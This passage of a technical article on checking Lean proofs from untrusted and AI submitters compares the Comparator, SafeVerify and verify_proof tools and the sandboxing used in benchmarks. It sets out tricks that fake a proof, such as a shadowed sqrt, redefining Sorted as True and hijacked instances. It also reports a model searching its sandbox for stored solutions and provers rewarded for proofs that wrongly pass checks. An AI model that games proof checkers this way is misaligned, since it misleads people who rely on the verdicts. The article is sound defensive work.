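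Niels Voss showed that banning the word `noncomputable` guarantees little. Suppose a student has to write a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. The student can prove by contradiction that a suitable function exists, then use the keyword `partial` to define a "program" of the required type that runs forever. The file does not contain `noncomputable`, but the program never returns a prime. GasStationManager had already banned `partial` too. Rute replied that the student doesn't need `partial`, because a standard Lean function can search through the numbers until it finds a prime. That program works, but it may be very slow, and banning words does not make it faster.

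## Comparing the compiled statement with a trusted copy

A text filter works on symbols whose meaning Lean has not yet fixed. Compilation turns every symbol into a constant with a full name and makes every hypothesis part of the theorem's type. A judge can therefore compile the trusted statement separately and have a program compare it with the submission's compiled statement. The program needs no list of suspicious constructs because it looks for differences between the compiled statements, whatever caused them.

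In May 2025, after the discovery of the incomplete proofs from DeepSeek's prover, Rute proposed that Lean's developers adopt such a program as an official tool. It would recheck the proof in a trusted kernel, track the axioms, and confirm that the theorem has the same type as a reference copy written by someone else. People had recommended lean4checker for such cases, but it only rechecks the declarations it finds in a compiled file, and the target theorem may not be among them. Mario Carneiro, author of the independent checker Lean4Lean, remarked that the file could even be empty.

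Two prototypes already compared statements, Rob Lewis's autograder and GasStationManager's SafeVerify. Rute wanted an official version so that the developers would treat any wrong acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug. In October, Henrik Böving described one, *Comparator*, in Rute's thread about the new verifier. According to its documentation, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) developed it with feedback from the organisers of AIMO, a series of competitions that needed a trustworthy way to judge language models' Lean proofs. Comparator is now also a command in Lean's standard build tool, `lake comparator`.

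### Comparator's six steps

Comparator works with two Lean files. The judge writes the challenge, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. The submitter writes the solution, which states the same theorem and proves it. For our first example, the challenge is one line:

```
theorem two_plus_two_eq_four : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 4 := sorry
```

A configuration file names both files, the theorems to check and the permitted axioms:

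```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["two_plus_two_eq_four"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

The solution may contain any number of other lemmas and definitions. Lean FRO lists six steps:

1. Build the challenge in a sandbox.
2. Export the compiled challenge, which means writing its declarations out as data that another program can parse.
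3. Build and export the solution in the same way.
4. Check that every declaration used in the challenge's theorem statements is the same in the solution.
5. Check that the proofs of these theorems use only the permitted axioms.
6. Replay the solution through Lean's kernel.

The export step exists because loading compiled files from an untrusted source is risky. The judge trusts the challenge, so sandboxing and exporting it are only extra precautions.

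Comparator compares the statements in step 4. It starts with the constants in each theorem's type, then follows their dependencies, and requires all of these constants to match. It also compares the basic declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel, even if the statement does not mention them. When Joseph Myers asked about altered basic definitions in October 2025, Böving conceded that a solution could in principle change the ones that the challenge did not use. The extra comparison prevents this for the declarations that the kernel treats specially.

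If Lean stopped reading the solution before the theorem, the compiled file lacks the theorem and Comparator rejects the solution. Most of Comparator's work goes into building and exporting the files safely. Böving said the checking logic without these safeguards took 176 lines of code.

### SafeVerify and verify_proof

*SafeVerify*, which GasStationManager adapted mostly from lean4checker, takes two files that the judge has already compiled, the trusted file and the submission. It replays both, then checks that every declaration in the trusted file has a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind (theorem, definition, axiom and so on) and type. The bodies of definitions must match too, unless the trusted definition depends on `sorry`, which marks it as something for the submitter to fill in. SafeVerify also rejects non-standard axioms and definitions marked `unsafe`, which Lean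 does not hold to its usual logical rules.

SafeVerify does not check imported files. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Carneiro pointed out that a submission could import another file written by the submitter, and that SafeVerify would accept its contents unchecked. GasStationManager's website accepts only single files and compiles them against a fixed installation of Lean, so the gap does not matter there.

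AXLE's tool `verify_proof` compiles the source text of both the trusted statement and the submission. According to Xin and colleagues, it rejects a declaration that contains `sorry`, uses a non-standard axiom, has a different type from the trusted one, or is marked `unsafe`. The tool's documentation, Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, adds a rule about definitions, which the sorted-list example below depends on. It also explains that the service normally replaces the submission's imports with a standard header, so both texts start from the same libraries.

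| | Comparator | SafeVerify | `verify_proof` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems compared | Those the judge lists | All in the trusted file | All in the trusted text |
| Definitions compared | All that the listed statements depend on | All in the trusted file | All in the trusted text |
| Imported definitions | Compared if the statements depend on them | Trusted | The same for both texts by default |
| Comparison of types | Exact | Exact | After computation by default, exact as an option |
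| Permitted axioms | The judge's list | The three standard ones | The three standard ones, with optional exceptions |
| Replay | Submission and its imports | Trusted file and submission, without their imports | None |

### The fake square root in a checker

To test the file with the shadowed `sqrt`, a judge could write this trusted statement:

```
import Mathlib
theorem impossible : Real.sqrt 4 = 4 := sorry
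```

The submission's theorem has the same name and reads `sqrt 4 = 4`. After compilation, the two types are roughly these:

```
@Eq ℝ (Real.sqrt 4) 4     -- trusted
@Eq ℝ (hack.sqrt 4) 4     -- submission
```

Both statements are equations between real numbers with 4 on the right, but the functions on the left differ, so the types do not match. When Xin and colleagues ran this example, `verify_proof` reported "expected type √4 = 4, got hack.sqrt 4 = 4". The expected type contains √ because Mathlib has that notation for `Real.sqrt`. The submission did not declare a notation for `hack.sqrt`, so its full name appears.

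If the submission had declared such a notation, the two halves of the message might have looked the same. The theorem would still have failed the comparison, because the program compares constants and prints them only to explain the result. A judge who sees a mismatch between identical-looking statements should therefore not dismiss it as a bug in the checker.

The other changes from earlier sections also leave traces in the compiled type:

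| Change | In the trusted type | In the submission's type |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's powers | Lean's instance for `^` | The submission's instance |
| Diamond's zero | Lean's instance for the numeral 0 | The submission's instance |
| Changed `<` in `squeezed` | The standard "less than" | `Nat.le` |
| Contradictory variable | No hypothesis | A number n and the hypothesis n < 0 |

### A changed definition under the same name

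In all these cases, the theorem's own type contains the difference. It need not. Suppose the trusted file asks for a proof that the list 0, 1, …, n − 1 is sorted:

```
def Sorted (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem range_sorted (n : Nat) : Sorted (List.range n) := sorry
```

`List.range n` is Lean's name for that list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element is less than or equal to every later one, which is what "sorted" should mean. The submission reads:

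```
def Sorted (l : List Nat) : Prop := True

theorem range_sorted (n : Nat) : Sorted (List.range n) := trivial
```

Here every list counts as sorted, including `[3, 1, 2]`. The kernel accepts `trivial`, Lean's standard proof of `True`, because `Sorted (List.range n)` unfolds to `True`. The theorem depends on no axioms. Lean at most warns that the definition does not use its argument `l`.

`#check range_sorted` prints the same line in both files:

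```
range_sorted (n : Nat) : Sorted (List.range n)
```

The options for full names and explicit arguments do not help, because `Sorted` is already the full name. Shadowing usually adds a prefix such as `hack.`, but this submission does not import the trusted file, so it could use the name `Sorted` itself. The compiled types are also identical, since each applies the constant `Sorted` to `List.range n` for all natural numbers n. A program that compared only the theorem's type would accept the submission.

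The two files differ in what their environments record for `Sorted`:

```
fun l => List.Pairwise (fun a b => a ≤ b) l     -- trusted
fun l => True                                   -- submission
```

So the program must compare the definition of `Sorted` as well. One level is still not enough. Suppose the trusted file had split the definition in two:

```
def InOrder (a b : Nat) : Prop := a ≤ b
def Sorted (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise InOrder
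```

A submission could copy the second line unchanged and define `InOrder` as always true. The theorem's type and the body of `Sorted` would both match the trusted file, but every list would again count as sorted.

The requirement can be stated exactly. Let E be the trusted environment and E′ the submission's, and write E(c) for everything that E records about the constant c, including its type and its definition. Let D be the smallest set such that

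- D contains every constant in the theorem's type, and
- if D contains a constant, it also contains every constant used in that constant's type or definition.

The two statements match if the theorem has the same type in both environments and

E(c) = E′(c) for every c in D.

For `range_sorted`, D contains `Nat`, `List.range` and `Sorted`, then `List.Pairwise` and the relation `≤`, and so on down to Lean's most basic types. If all of these match, unfolding the statement gives the same result at every step in both environments. The comparison excludes the target theorem's proof, since the submission is supposed to supply a new one. Pollack recommended that people read this same collection of definitions.

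Comparator follows this rule in step 4. The Lean Language Reference confirms that a positive verdict covers all definitions the statements use, directly or indirectly. SafeVerify checks every definition in the trusted file instead of following dependencies, so it rejects the false `Sorted` with the message "definition type or value mismatch". It would catch the altered `InOrder` the same way.

Xin and colleagues' list of rules for `verify_proof` does not make clear whether the tool catches the false `Sorted`, because that definition does not change the theorem's type. According to Axiom Math's documentation, if the trusted text contains `def foo := 5`, the submission must define `foo` with the same value. The documentation also lists an error message for a definition whose type or value has changed. The tool therefore rejects both versions of the trick, provided that the judge's trusted text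 includes the definitions.

The altered `year` in one of the LongCat team's examples was a change of this kind.

### Import order

The comparison is only as good as the trusted copy, and a judge can spoil that copy by compiling it in the wrong place. Suppose Lee's file is called `Attempt.lean`, and a judge who wants to be careful retypes Fermat's Last Theorem in a new file:

```
import Attempt

theorem check (a b c n : Nat) (h : 2 < n ∧ 0 < a ∧ 0 < b) :
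    ¬ (a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n) :=
  fermat a b c n h
```

This compiles. The judge wrote the whole statement, but the import brought in Lee's instance, under which every power is 1, and Lean used that instance to interpret the judge's text too. In the notation of the previous section, the judge wanted elab(E, s) and got elab(E′, s). Comparing `check` with `fermat` would then show no difference between the statements, even though both are wrong.

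Commelin's warning in Lee's thread, which an earlier section mentioned, was about this. Lean must elaborate the trusted statement before it reads anything from the submission, or in a process that never reads it. One way is to put the statement in its own file as a definition, as SAIR Foundation's judge does with `Goal`:

```
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : Nat, 2 < n ∧ 0 < a ∧ 0 < b → ¬ (a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n)
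```

The submission imports this file and proves a theorem of type `FermatStatement`. Lee's proof then fails, because the lemma that every power is 1 is about a different operation. A third file may import both files, as long as it refers to the statement by name instead of restating it. It should use `_root_.FermatStatement`, in case a namespace in the submission contains another definition with that name.

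Carneiro preferred this arrangement when Rute proposed the official checker. Lean handles two environments poorly when neither extends the other, so Carneiro thought it easier for the proof to extend the environment that contains the statement. A program then only has to run the kernel to check that the proof has the required type. Rute replied that training problems and student exercises rarely consist of a single named proposition, and that the scheme becomes awkward when the submitter must also supply definitions.

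Lean compiles the two files separately, and neither imports the other. Comparator then compares the exported declarations as data, so it never combines the two environments. A submitter can therefore write the theorem in the usual way, with its full statement, without being able to influence how Lean interprets the judge's version.

### Exact and computed equality

A program can compare two types exactly, or it can first have the kernel unfold definitions and compute. Two terms that agree after this computation are definitionally equal. For example, `2 + 2 = 4` and `4 = 4` are different terms but are definitionally equal. Comparator and SafeVerify require identical terms. `verify_proof` computes before comparing unless the user turns that step off.

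Accepting definitionally equal statements does not weaken the check, because the kernel accepts a proof of one as a proof of the other. This holds only if the computation uses the trusted definitions. Otherwise, for example, the false `Sorted` would compute to `True`.

Exact comparison is better when the form of an expression matters. In Rute's thread on the new verifier, Myers gave the example of a problem whose answer should be a numeral, where an unevaluated expression may be indistinguishable after computation from the number it stands for. But Myers also noted that, with different imports, Lean may find the same operation through a different chain of instances, and an exact comparison will treat the two results as different. Böving confirmed that Comparator's comparison is exact.

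#### Helper definitions that Lean names itself

Eric Wieser found an honest proof that exact comparison rejects, and posted it in reply to Aniva (2025), in *Track checking function in Pantograph*. The trusted file states that no pair of natural numbers has a negative product:

```
theorem foo : { (x, y) | x * y < 0 } = ∅ := by
  sorry
```

The submission repeats the theorem and proves it with `simp`, but first gives the set a name:

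```
def bar := { (x, y) | x * y < 0 }
```

The theorem has the same text and mathematical meaning in both files. To interpret the set, Lean creates a small helper function that takes a pair apart. In the trusted file, Lean names this helper `foo._match_1`. In the submission, Lean has already created a helper for `bar`, so it reuses `bar._match_1`. The compiled statements therefore contain different constants, and an exact comparison fails.

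Aniva's tool Pantograph rejected the submission, and Böving said that Comparator and SafeVerify would do the same. Wieser regarded the two statements as equal after enough unfolding. Böving thought they were at best provably equal, a weaker relation because someone would have to write a proof connecting them. Aniva then found that Pantograph could accept the example if it unfolded every definition not in both files.

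Böving advised against doing "anything clever", because it would probably cause trouble eventually in a checker that people need to trust. Aniva later found that Pantograph could accept the example if it unfolded every definition that was not in both files. Böving's caution is sensible for a final check, because an author can rearrange a file that was wrongly rejected, while a wrongly accepted proof may go unnoticed. In training, frequent false rejections would matter more, because they withhold rewards from valid proofs.

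As a workaround, Böving also suggested keeping the target statement as a definition in a separate file that the submitter doesn't change. Lean then elaborates the set once, before `bar` exists, and both sides refer to the result by the same name. This prevents the false alarm and also protects against Lee's instance.

#### Honest proofs that fail after computation

A checker that computes before comparing can still reject valid proofs. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Thomas Zhu replied to Rute (2025) by describing the checks for Seed-Prover, another Lean prover. For final results, the team checked that the type of the proved theorem was definitionally equal to the original. This rejected a few valid proofs, for example when the standard header added the line `open Classical` before the theorem.

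That line activates an instance that uses `Classical.choice` to decide whether any proposition is true. Some statements contain such a decision as a hidden argument, such as those that count the members of a finite set with a certain property. Lean may use an ordinary algorithm for this in one file and the classical instance in the other. The two provably give the same answers, but the classical instance does not compute, so the kernel cannot reduce them to a common form. The Seed-Prover team inspected these cases by hand and found no cheating. The simplest way to prevent the mismatch is to use the same header in both files.

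#### Private helpers in SafeVerify

SafeVerify can also reject a proof whose main theorem matches exactly. A Lean author can mark a declaration `private` to keep other files from using it by name. Lean then builds the name of the file, or module, into the declaration's full name. Suppose the trusted file and the submission both contain a private definition `castForm` in the namespace `Paper`. After compilation, the two full names are:

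```
_private.Target.0.Paper.castForm
_private.Submission.0.Paper.castForm
```

SafeVerify goes through everything in the trusted file. When it fails to find the first name in the submission, it reports "declaration not found in submission" and rejects the whole file, even though the helper's source text is identical. All seven disagreements between SafeVerify and `verify_proof` in Xin and colleagues' sample of requests had this cause. Comparator starts from the listed theorems, so it ignores a helper that the statement does not use.

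Xin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a theorem whose statement contains `castForm`, and they write that Comparator accepts it. This is surprising because the two compiled statements would contain different private names, and an exact comparison ought to reject them. A judge can avoid the question by keeping private definitions out of the trusted file.

### What Comparator guarantees, and on what assumptions

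If Comparator accepts a submission, it guarantees three things about each listed theorem:

- Its statement is the same as in the challenge, including all the definitions that it depends on.
- Its proof uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones.
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof, as does every additional kernel that the judge has configured.

These guarantees depend on assumptions, of which The Lean Language Reference's *Lake* lists seven:

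1. Everything that the challenge file imports is trustworthy.
2. The project's build configuration is trustworthy, and so are the dependencies that it names.
3. The build starts from a clean state, with no files left over from an earlier build.
4. A working sandbox is available for building the solution.
5. The user running Comparator has no special privileges on the machine.
6. No flaw causes all the kernels in use to accept the same incorrect proof.
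7. The solution does not exploit an unknown weakness in the machine's other software or its hardware.

The judge must also trust Comparator's code and Lean's logic. Before Lean 4.33.0, judges who used only Lean's own kernel could not rely on assumption 6, because of bugs that The Lean Language Reference lists as fixed in that version.

Lean FRO's original documentation had a stricter version of the third assumption, which was that the judge must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because code that runs during compilation could alter the challenge file. In Rute's thread, Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on Erdős problems, found this hard to reconcile with normal practice, because people often work on parts of a solution for a long time and compile it repeatedly.

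Chris Henson suggested deleting the build directory or starting from a fresh copy of the project. Rute answered that authors can compile as often as they like if the challenge is stored somewhere safe, such as an online repository. For the strictest check, someone then puts the challenge and solution files together on a new machine. Deleting only the build directory is less safe because it would not restore an altered challenge file. Rute also thought that such an attack was beyond current AI and almost all Lean users, and that people with no reason to suspect one should still use Comparator, even if they had already compiled the solution.

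Judges are most likely to get the first assumption wrong, through no fault of the submitter. If the challenge defines "sorted" incorrectly, Comparator will require the submission to use the same incorrect definition. Rute expected that challenges would often contain mistakes, and that judges would often face a proof with no challenge written in advance.

For long AI-written projects of that sort, Rute wanted a program to extract the theorem and the definitions behind it into a new challenge file. Böving called this "an easy trap for correctness". With the false `Sorted`, for example, the program would copy the definition `True` into the challenge, and the comparison would succeed. Rute suggested that the judge could instead restate the theorem independently and use the submitted work to prove the new version. That proof would fail if the submission used the false `Sorted`.

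Rute later recommended extraction anyway when there is no adversary, because it leaves a short file that a person can inspect. Somebody who reads two lines of Lean will notice that `Sorted` means `True`, but might miss it in a project of several thousand lines.

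## Choosing the checks and running them safely

The Lean Language Reference presents four checks in order of strictness. The first is the pair of blue ticks in the editor, or a command-line build that finishes without errors or warnings. The second is `#print axioms`. The third is replay with lean4checker. Comparator, with a trusted statement, comes last. Each step detects faults that the earlier ones miss:

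| Fault in the submission | First step that detects it |
|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem itself | Blue ticks |
| `sorry` in a lemma that the theorem uses | Axiom list |
| An invented axiom | Axiom list |
| A declaration that the kernel never checked | Replay |
| A changed notation, instance or definition | Comparator |

Only Comparator protects the meaning of the statement. According to the manual, the first three checks are meaningful only if you already believe the formal statement says what it should. Even replay depends on nobody having used Lean's extensibility to change how Lean interprets the theorem. Lee's version of Fermat's Last Theorem passes all three because it is a valid proof about a power operation that always returns 1.

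Comparator also checks the axioms and replays the proof, so a judge who has a trusted statement doesn't need to run the earlier steps separately. Those steps still give authors quick feedback on their own work.

A separate axiom check is safer if it lists the permitted names rather than the forbidden ones. Through version 4.28, Lean recorded proofs that relied on running compiled code under the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, it has created a new axiom for each such computation, so a script that looks only for the old name will miss all of these proofs. They are common enough to affect results. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) screened the accepted proofs of a rival prover, AxProverBase, and had to remove 35 from nine runs because they relied on compiled code.

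An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference described Comparator as necessary only for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to these examples and recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. Since the manual classes all unreviewed AI proofs as malicious, the recommendation now covers most of what a prover produces.

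### Isolating compilation

A judge should not try the four checks in order on an untrusted file, because the first three already run the submitter's code. Even opening the file in an editor to look for the ticks runs this code. Unless the judge restricts it, the code can do anything the judge's own account can do, such as rewrite the trusted statement or replace the checker. The Lean Language Reference warns that once this happens, "no further meaningful checks are possible".

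Language models do explore the machines they work on. Moalla and colleagues' program h1 lets a model work on a Lean proof, with feedback from the compiler, until its budget runs out. They saw a model use the tool for testing Lean snippets as a command line to search the file system for a stored solution. They added a warning to the prompt that such searches waste effort, but even without the warning the model would have found nothing, because the sandbox contained no solutions.

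For safety, the submission must compile somewhere it can't alter anything the judge relies on, and the program that decides the verdict must run somewhere else. In the July 2026 version of Comparator that Lean FRO documents, the code being compiled could write only to the project's build directory and the system's device files. It could read the whole file system, so a judge should keep passwords and unpublished solutions off that machine.

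### Three containers for one submission

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a pipeline that separates these stages. The benchmark consists of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences that a team at Google DeepMind had already formalised in Lean. A language model must prove each conjecture or its negation. The model has full command-line access to its working environment, so it could tamper with Lean, Mathlib or its copy of the statement.

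Each attempt therefore uses three containers (isolated environments on one machine), none of which has network access:

1. In the agent container, the model works on its proof. Only the Lean source text of the submission leaves this container.
2. The compile container has a clean copy of Lean. It turns the source text into a compiled file.
3. The scorer container compiles the benchmark's own copy of the statement and runs SafeVerify on the two compiled files.

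Any changes the model has made to its copy of Mathlib have no effect, because the second container uses a clean one. Malicious code in the submission can run in the second container, but the verdict comes from the third. According to Adamczewski, the judge still relies on Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between containers.

The compiled file could also be a weak point, because it passes from the container that ran the submitter's code to the one that decides whether to accept the proof. The manual warns that lean4checker, on which SafeVerify is based, does not validate the format of the files it reads. Comparator's export step guards against this.

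Adamczewski's later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, uses Comparator and needs only two containers, one for the agent and one for Comparator, which does its own sandboxing.

Moalla and colleagues built a similar pipeline around SafeVerify. They chose it partly because their computing environment did not support Comparator's sandbox, and partly because SafeVerify can accept a disproof in place of a proof. This choice meant they had to isolate compilation themselves. Their program compiles each submission in a fresh sandbox with no network connection and read-only libraries, and it never uses files that the prover compiled.

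### Trusted files and the solver's files

Lean Eval, a public benchmark from the Lean project, assigns every file in a problem's directory either to the benchmark or to the solver:

| File | Contents | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| `Challenge.lean` | The trusted statement, with `sorry` as its proof | Benchmark |
| `Solution.lean` | A fixed bridge to the solver's theorem | Benchmark |
| `config.json`, `lakefile.toml` | Settings for Comparator and the build | Benchmark |
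| `Submission.lean` and the `Submission` folder | The proof, helper lemmas and definitions | Solver |

Solvers can organise their work as they like without touching the statement. Editing the trusted files on their own computer doesn't affect the official result, because each run takes these files from a clean copy, according to the benchmark's security policy, published by leanprover, the Lean project's GitHub organisation.

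The bridge has to import the solver's file, so an instance in the submission could change how Lean reads the theorem in `Solution.lean`, which is the import-order problem from the previous section. This does no harm here because `Challenge.lean` does not import the submission, and Comparator would detect that the two statements differ.

Lean Eval also allows solutions, but not problem statements, to import three libraries besides Mathlib, including one on the classification of finite simple groups. A mistaken definition in one of these libraries therefore cannot change the meaning of a problem statement.

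The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Automatic tests confirm that every statement compiles in both, but they do not check that it means the same thing in both. If a Mathlib definition changed between versions, the same text would state two different problems. The service records the Lean version and the exact benchmark version with each result, so a reader can tell which statement the solver proved.

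Lean Eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* states that a solution only has to be correct and pass Comparator. Nobody judges how readable or reusable it is.

### Rechecking 147 accepted proofs

SafeVerify and Comparator have the same purpose, so running both on the same submissions is a useful test of each. Adamczewski did this with everything that Claude Opus 4.8 had submitted for the 492 conjectures. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these and accepted solutions to two others, which SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. The total fell to 144, and the model's score fell from 30% to 29%.

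Adamczewski attributes the five rejections to "an unusual defect" in the Lean versions of those conjectures but does not describe it. A difference between the tools could explain the rejections. According to its documentation, SafeVerify lets a submission fill in any trusted definition that depends on `sorry`, while Comparator allows this only for definitions that the judge has listed. If someone had accidentally left a `sorry` in a definition, SafeVerify would have let the model choose that definition and Comparator would have rejected the result. This is only a guess, but Adamczewski has published the submissions and the checker's output, so others can investigate.

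The five cases are about 3% of the accepted solutions. This is a small share for a benchmark score, but a mathematician who wants to cite one of those solutions needs to know whether it is among the five. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions.

### What a second kernel adds

Comparator can require more than one kernel to accept a proof. For possibly malicious submissions, the Lean Language Reference recommends the command `lake comparator --paranoid`, which uses several independently written kernels. Lean now comes with five:

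- the official kernel;
- con-leche and con-ron, two formally verified kernels, written in Lean and Rust;
- Lean4Lean, an independent and partly verified kernel written in Lean;
- Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

Let Aᵢ be the set of invalid proofs that kernel i would accept because of a bug. A judge who uses only the first kernel is exposed to everything in A₁. With k kernels, an invalid proof has to be in

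A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ,

which can only shrink as k grows. How much it shrinks depends on how different the kernels are. A typing error in one program is unlikely to recur in another, but two programmers may misunderstand the same rule of Lean's logic.

The kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in version 4.33.0 show that this protection is worth having. Lean Eval always requires both the official kernel and Nanoda. Running the second kernel seems to add only a modest amount of time. In January 2026, in the thread where Colboubrani had written about axioms, James Hanson asked why Nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel at checking Mathlib.

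Additional kernels can also make a valid proof fail, because one of them may run out of time or memory. A judge should treat such a failure as a missing verdict and retry with higher limits.

All the kernels receive the same exported data, so they do not protect against errors in the export, in Comparator's own code or in the sandbox. They also check the same statement, so every correct kernel will accept `squeezed`, despite its altered `<`.

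A kernel cannot help if the trusted statement is wrong. Adamczewski (2026) announced the results in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* on a mailing list for people interested in integer sequences, and readers soon found examples of this problem. One conjecture states that a certain sequence has a value for every positive integer n, but the Lean version also included n = 0, and the model used that case to disprove that version. In another formalisation, two sequences had apparently been mixed up. One reader asked how a wrong disproof could pass automatic verification, and Adamczewski replied that these problems were misformalised.

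An independent checker can still help a person read the statement. Some print the terms they receive in a raw form that does not depend on the source file's notation or grammar. This form is close to the plain official syntax that Pollack wanted, although long theorems are tedious to read in it.

### Speed and agreement

To measure the computational demands of stricter checking, Xin and colleagues ran 1,000 random AXLE requests through `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and Comparator. Each program ran on the same type of machine, with 16 virtual processors. It handled four requests at a time and had up to ten minutes for each.

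| | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Average time | 9.2 s | 37 s | 151 s |
| Requests per second | 0.43 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Reached a verdict | 100% | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The average times are calculated from the totals that Xin and colleagues report. At the median, Comparator takes 99 times as long as `verify_proof`, but on average only 16 times as long, because a minority of difficult files slow down all three programs. AXLE keeps Mathlib in memory, whereas the other two programs reload it for every request and then replay the submission's declarations. Lean's developers have since built Comparator into Lean's build tool, so its current speed may differ.

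`verify_proof` agreed with Comparator on all 938 requests that Comparator decided. It agreed with SafeVerify on 992 of 999, and the seven disagreements came from private helper names. For this test, Xin and colleagues set `verify_proof` to require identical statements, as the other two do. The results therefore don't show how often it would agree with them under its default setting, which computes before comparing statements. The comparison with Comparator also leaves out the 62 requests on which Comparator ran out of time, which are probably the largest proofs.

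Perfect agreement on this sample of 1,000 requests is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because the requests came from cooperating clients. An attacker would look for a file on which the checkers disagree, and such files exist. Xin and colleagues publish one that `verify_proof` accepts and a replay rejects, and the test suites of the stricter tools contain others. A prover in training falls between a cooperating client and an attacker, because it isn't trying to attack the checker but is rewarded whenever it happens to produce a file that the checker wrongly accepts.

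### The cost of 100,000 candidates

Suppose a training run produces 100,000 candidate proofs, about as difficult as those in the sample. On one such machine, checking them all takes

- 100,000 / 0.43 ≈ 233,000 seconds, or 2.7 days, with `verify_proof`;
- 100,000 / 0.107 ≈ 935,000 seconds, or 10.8 days, with SafeVerify;
- 100,000 / 0.026 ≈ 3,850,000 seconds, or 44.5 days, with Comparator.

An estimate from the median times would be badly wrong. For `verify_proof` it would give under seven hours instead of 65.

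The work is easy to divide among machines. With Comparator, 45 machines would finish in a day, which a company that trains large models can afford. The delay is a greater problem than the expense, because the next training step may depend on the verdicts. Finishing in an hour would take about 1,070 machines, and a single difficult proof could still hold up the whole batch for ten minutes.

It is cheaper to run the fast check first and give Comparator only the proofs that pass. If a fraction p of the candidates pass, the total time in hours on one machine is about

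T(p) = 65 + 1,068p.

In Xin and colleagues' sample, p was about 0.06, which gives 131 hours, or five and a half days instead of 44.5. With p = 0.5, checking would take 25 days. About half of the repaired LongCat model's proofs passed its stricter check, so p = 0.5 is realistic for a good prover on training problems. Both times may be too low, because a valid proof probably takes longer to check than one that fails early.

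This arrangement is as strict as using Comparator alone, because a proof counts only if Comparator accepts it. But it can lose valid proofs that the fast check rejects.

If even this is too slow, the developers can reward proofs that pass the fast check and have Comparator audit a random sample of them. When a fraction f of the accepted proofs are invalid in a way that Comparator detects, a sample of n contains at least one of them with probability

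1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1%, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one such proof, and checking it takes a little over three hours on one machine. Widespread cheating can be found with a much smaller sample. If Comparator rejected 71% of the accepted proofs, as the stricter check did in the LongCat case, a sample of three would have about a 98% chance of including a rejected proof.

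An audit does not undo the effect of rewards the model has already received, so developers also need saved versions of the model to return to, as the LongCat team had. They should look at each rejected proof before concluding that the model is cheating, because an exact comparison sometimes rejects a legitimate proof.

### Checks for training, benchmarks and prizes

These figures suggest different checks for different purposes:

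| Purpose | Every submission | Submissions that pass | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Isolated compilation, statement comparison and axiom check | Comparator on a random sample | Proofs that the audit rejects |
| Benchmark | The same fast check, if there are many submissions | Comparator with at least two kernels | All statements before release, and surprisingly easy solutions |
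| Prize or open problem | Comparator with `--paranoid` on a clean machine | A second run by someone else | The statement and every definition behind it |

Even the fast check in training has to compare statements. In the Seed-Prover checks that Thomas Zhu described to Rute, the comparison came only at the end, after a first stage that checked for errors, unfinished proofs and non-standard axioms. Lee's file would pass that first stage, so a prover rewarded for passing it could learn the same trick.

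Running Comparator on only a sample of the proofs that pass the fast check is less strict than what the manual recommends and what Ammanamanchi and colleagues want for rewards. A team that can wait for Comparator to check every such proof should do so. Sampling is a compromise for teams that cannot wait, and it is safe only if somebody acts on the results quickly.

Comparator is rarely too slow for a benchmark. At the measured speed, it checks 492 submissions in a little over five hours on one machine. The time limit needs more thought, because Comparator failed to reach a verdict on 6% of AXLE's requests within ten minutes, and proofs of research problems can be far longer than usual. The longest that h1 produced had 7,124 lines. A benchmark that counts timeouts as failures may therefore reject correct proofs of hard problems.

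The cost of generating each solution with a model can help people decide which solutions to read first. Both of the doubtful disproofs that readers found cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski advises scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for under five dollars. A low cost can also mean that the conjecture was easy and nobody had tried it, so it is only a reason to reread the statement.

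A prize attracts few submissions, and they don't need quick decisions, so the judge can raise the time limit until every kernel either accepts or rejects the proof. Most of the effort should go into the trusted statement. The judge should publish it before anyone submits a proof, so that specialists can object to a definition while nobody has a claim to the money.

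## When the submitter also writes the definitions

A judge can publish a famous conjecture in Lean before any proofs arrive, but much other work comes without a complete trusted statement. A competition problem may ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a model may write a program together with the specification it has to meet. Some authors submit a finished project built on their own definitions. In these cases Comparator has less to compare, and someone has to judge the part that the submitter wrote.

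### Definition holes

A judge who wants the solver to find something can leave a definition hole, which is a definition in the trusted statement with `sorry` as its value. In Lean FRO's example, the hole is a number called `large`, and the theorem states that 37 is less than `large`. A submission may define `large` as 38 and prove that 37 < 38.

Comparator can't compare the hole's value with the challenge, because the challenge doesn't contain one. It checks that the name and type match, that the definition relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Beyond that, only the theorem limits what the submitter can write, and some theorems don't limit it enough. Lean FRO warns about a challenge that amounts to this:

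```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem answer_correct : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The judge wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and expects `True` or `False` in the hole. A submission can put the question there instead:

```
def Answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem answer_correct : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := Iff.rfl
```

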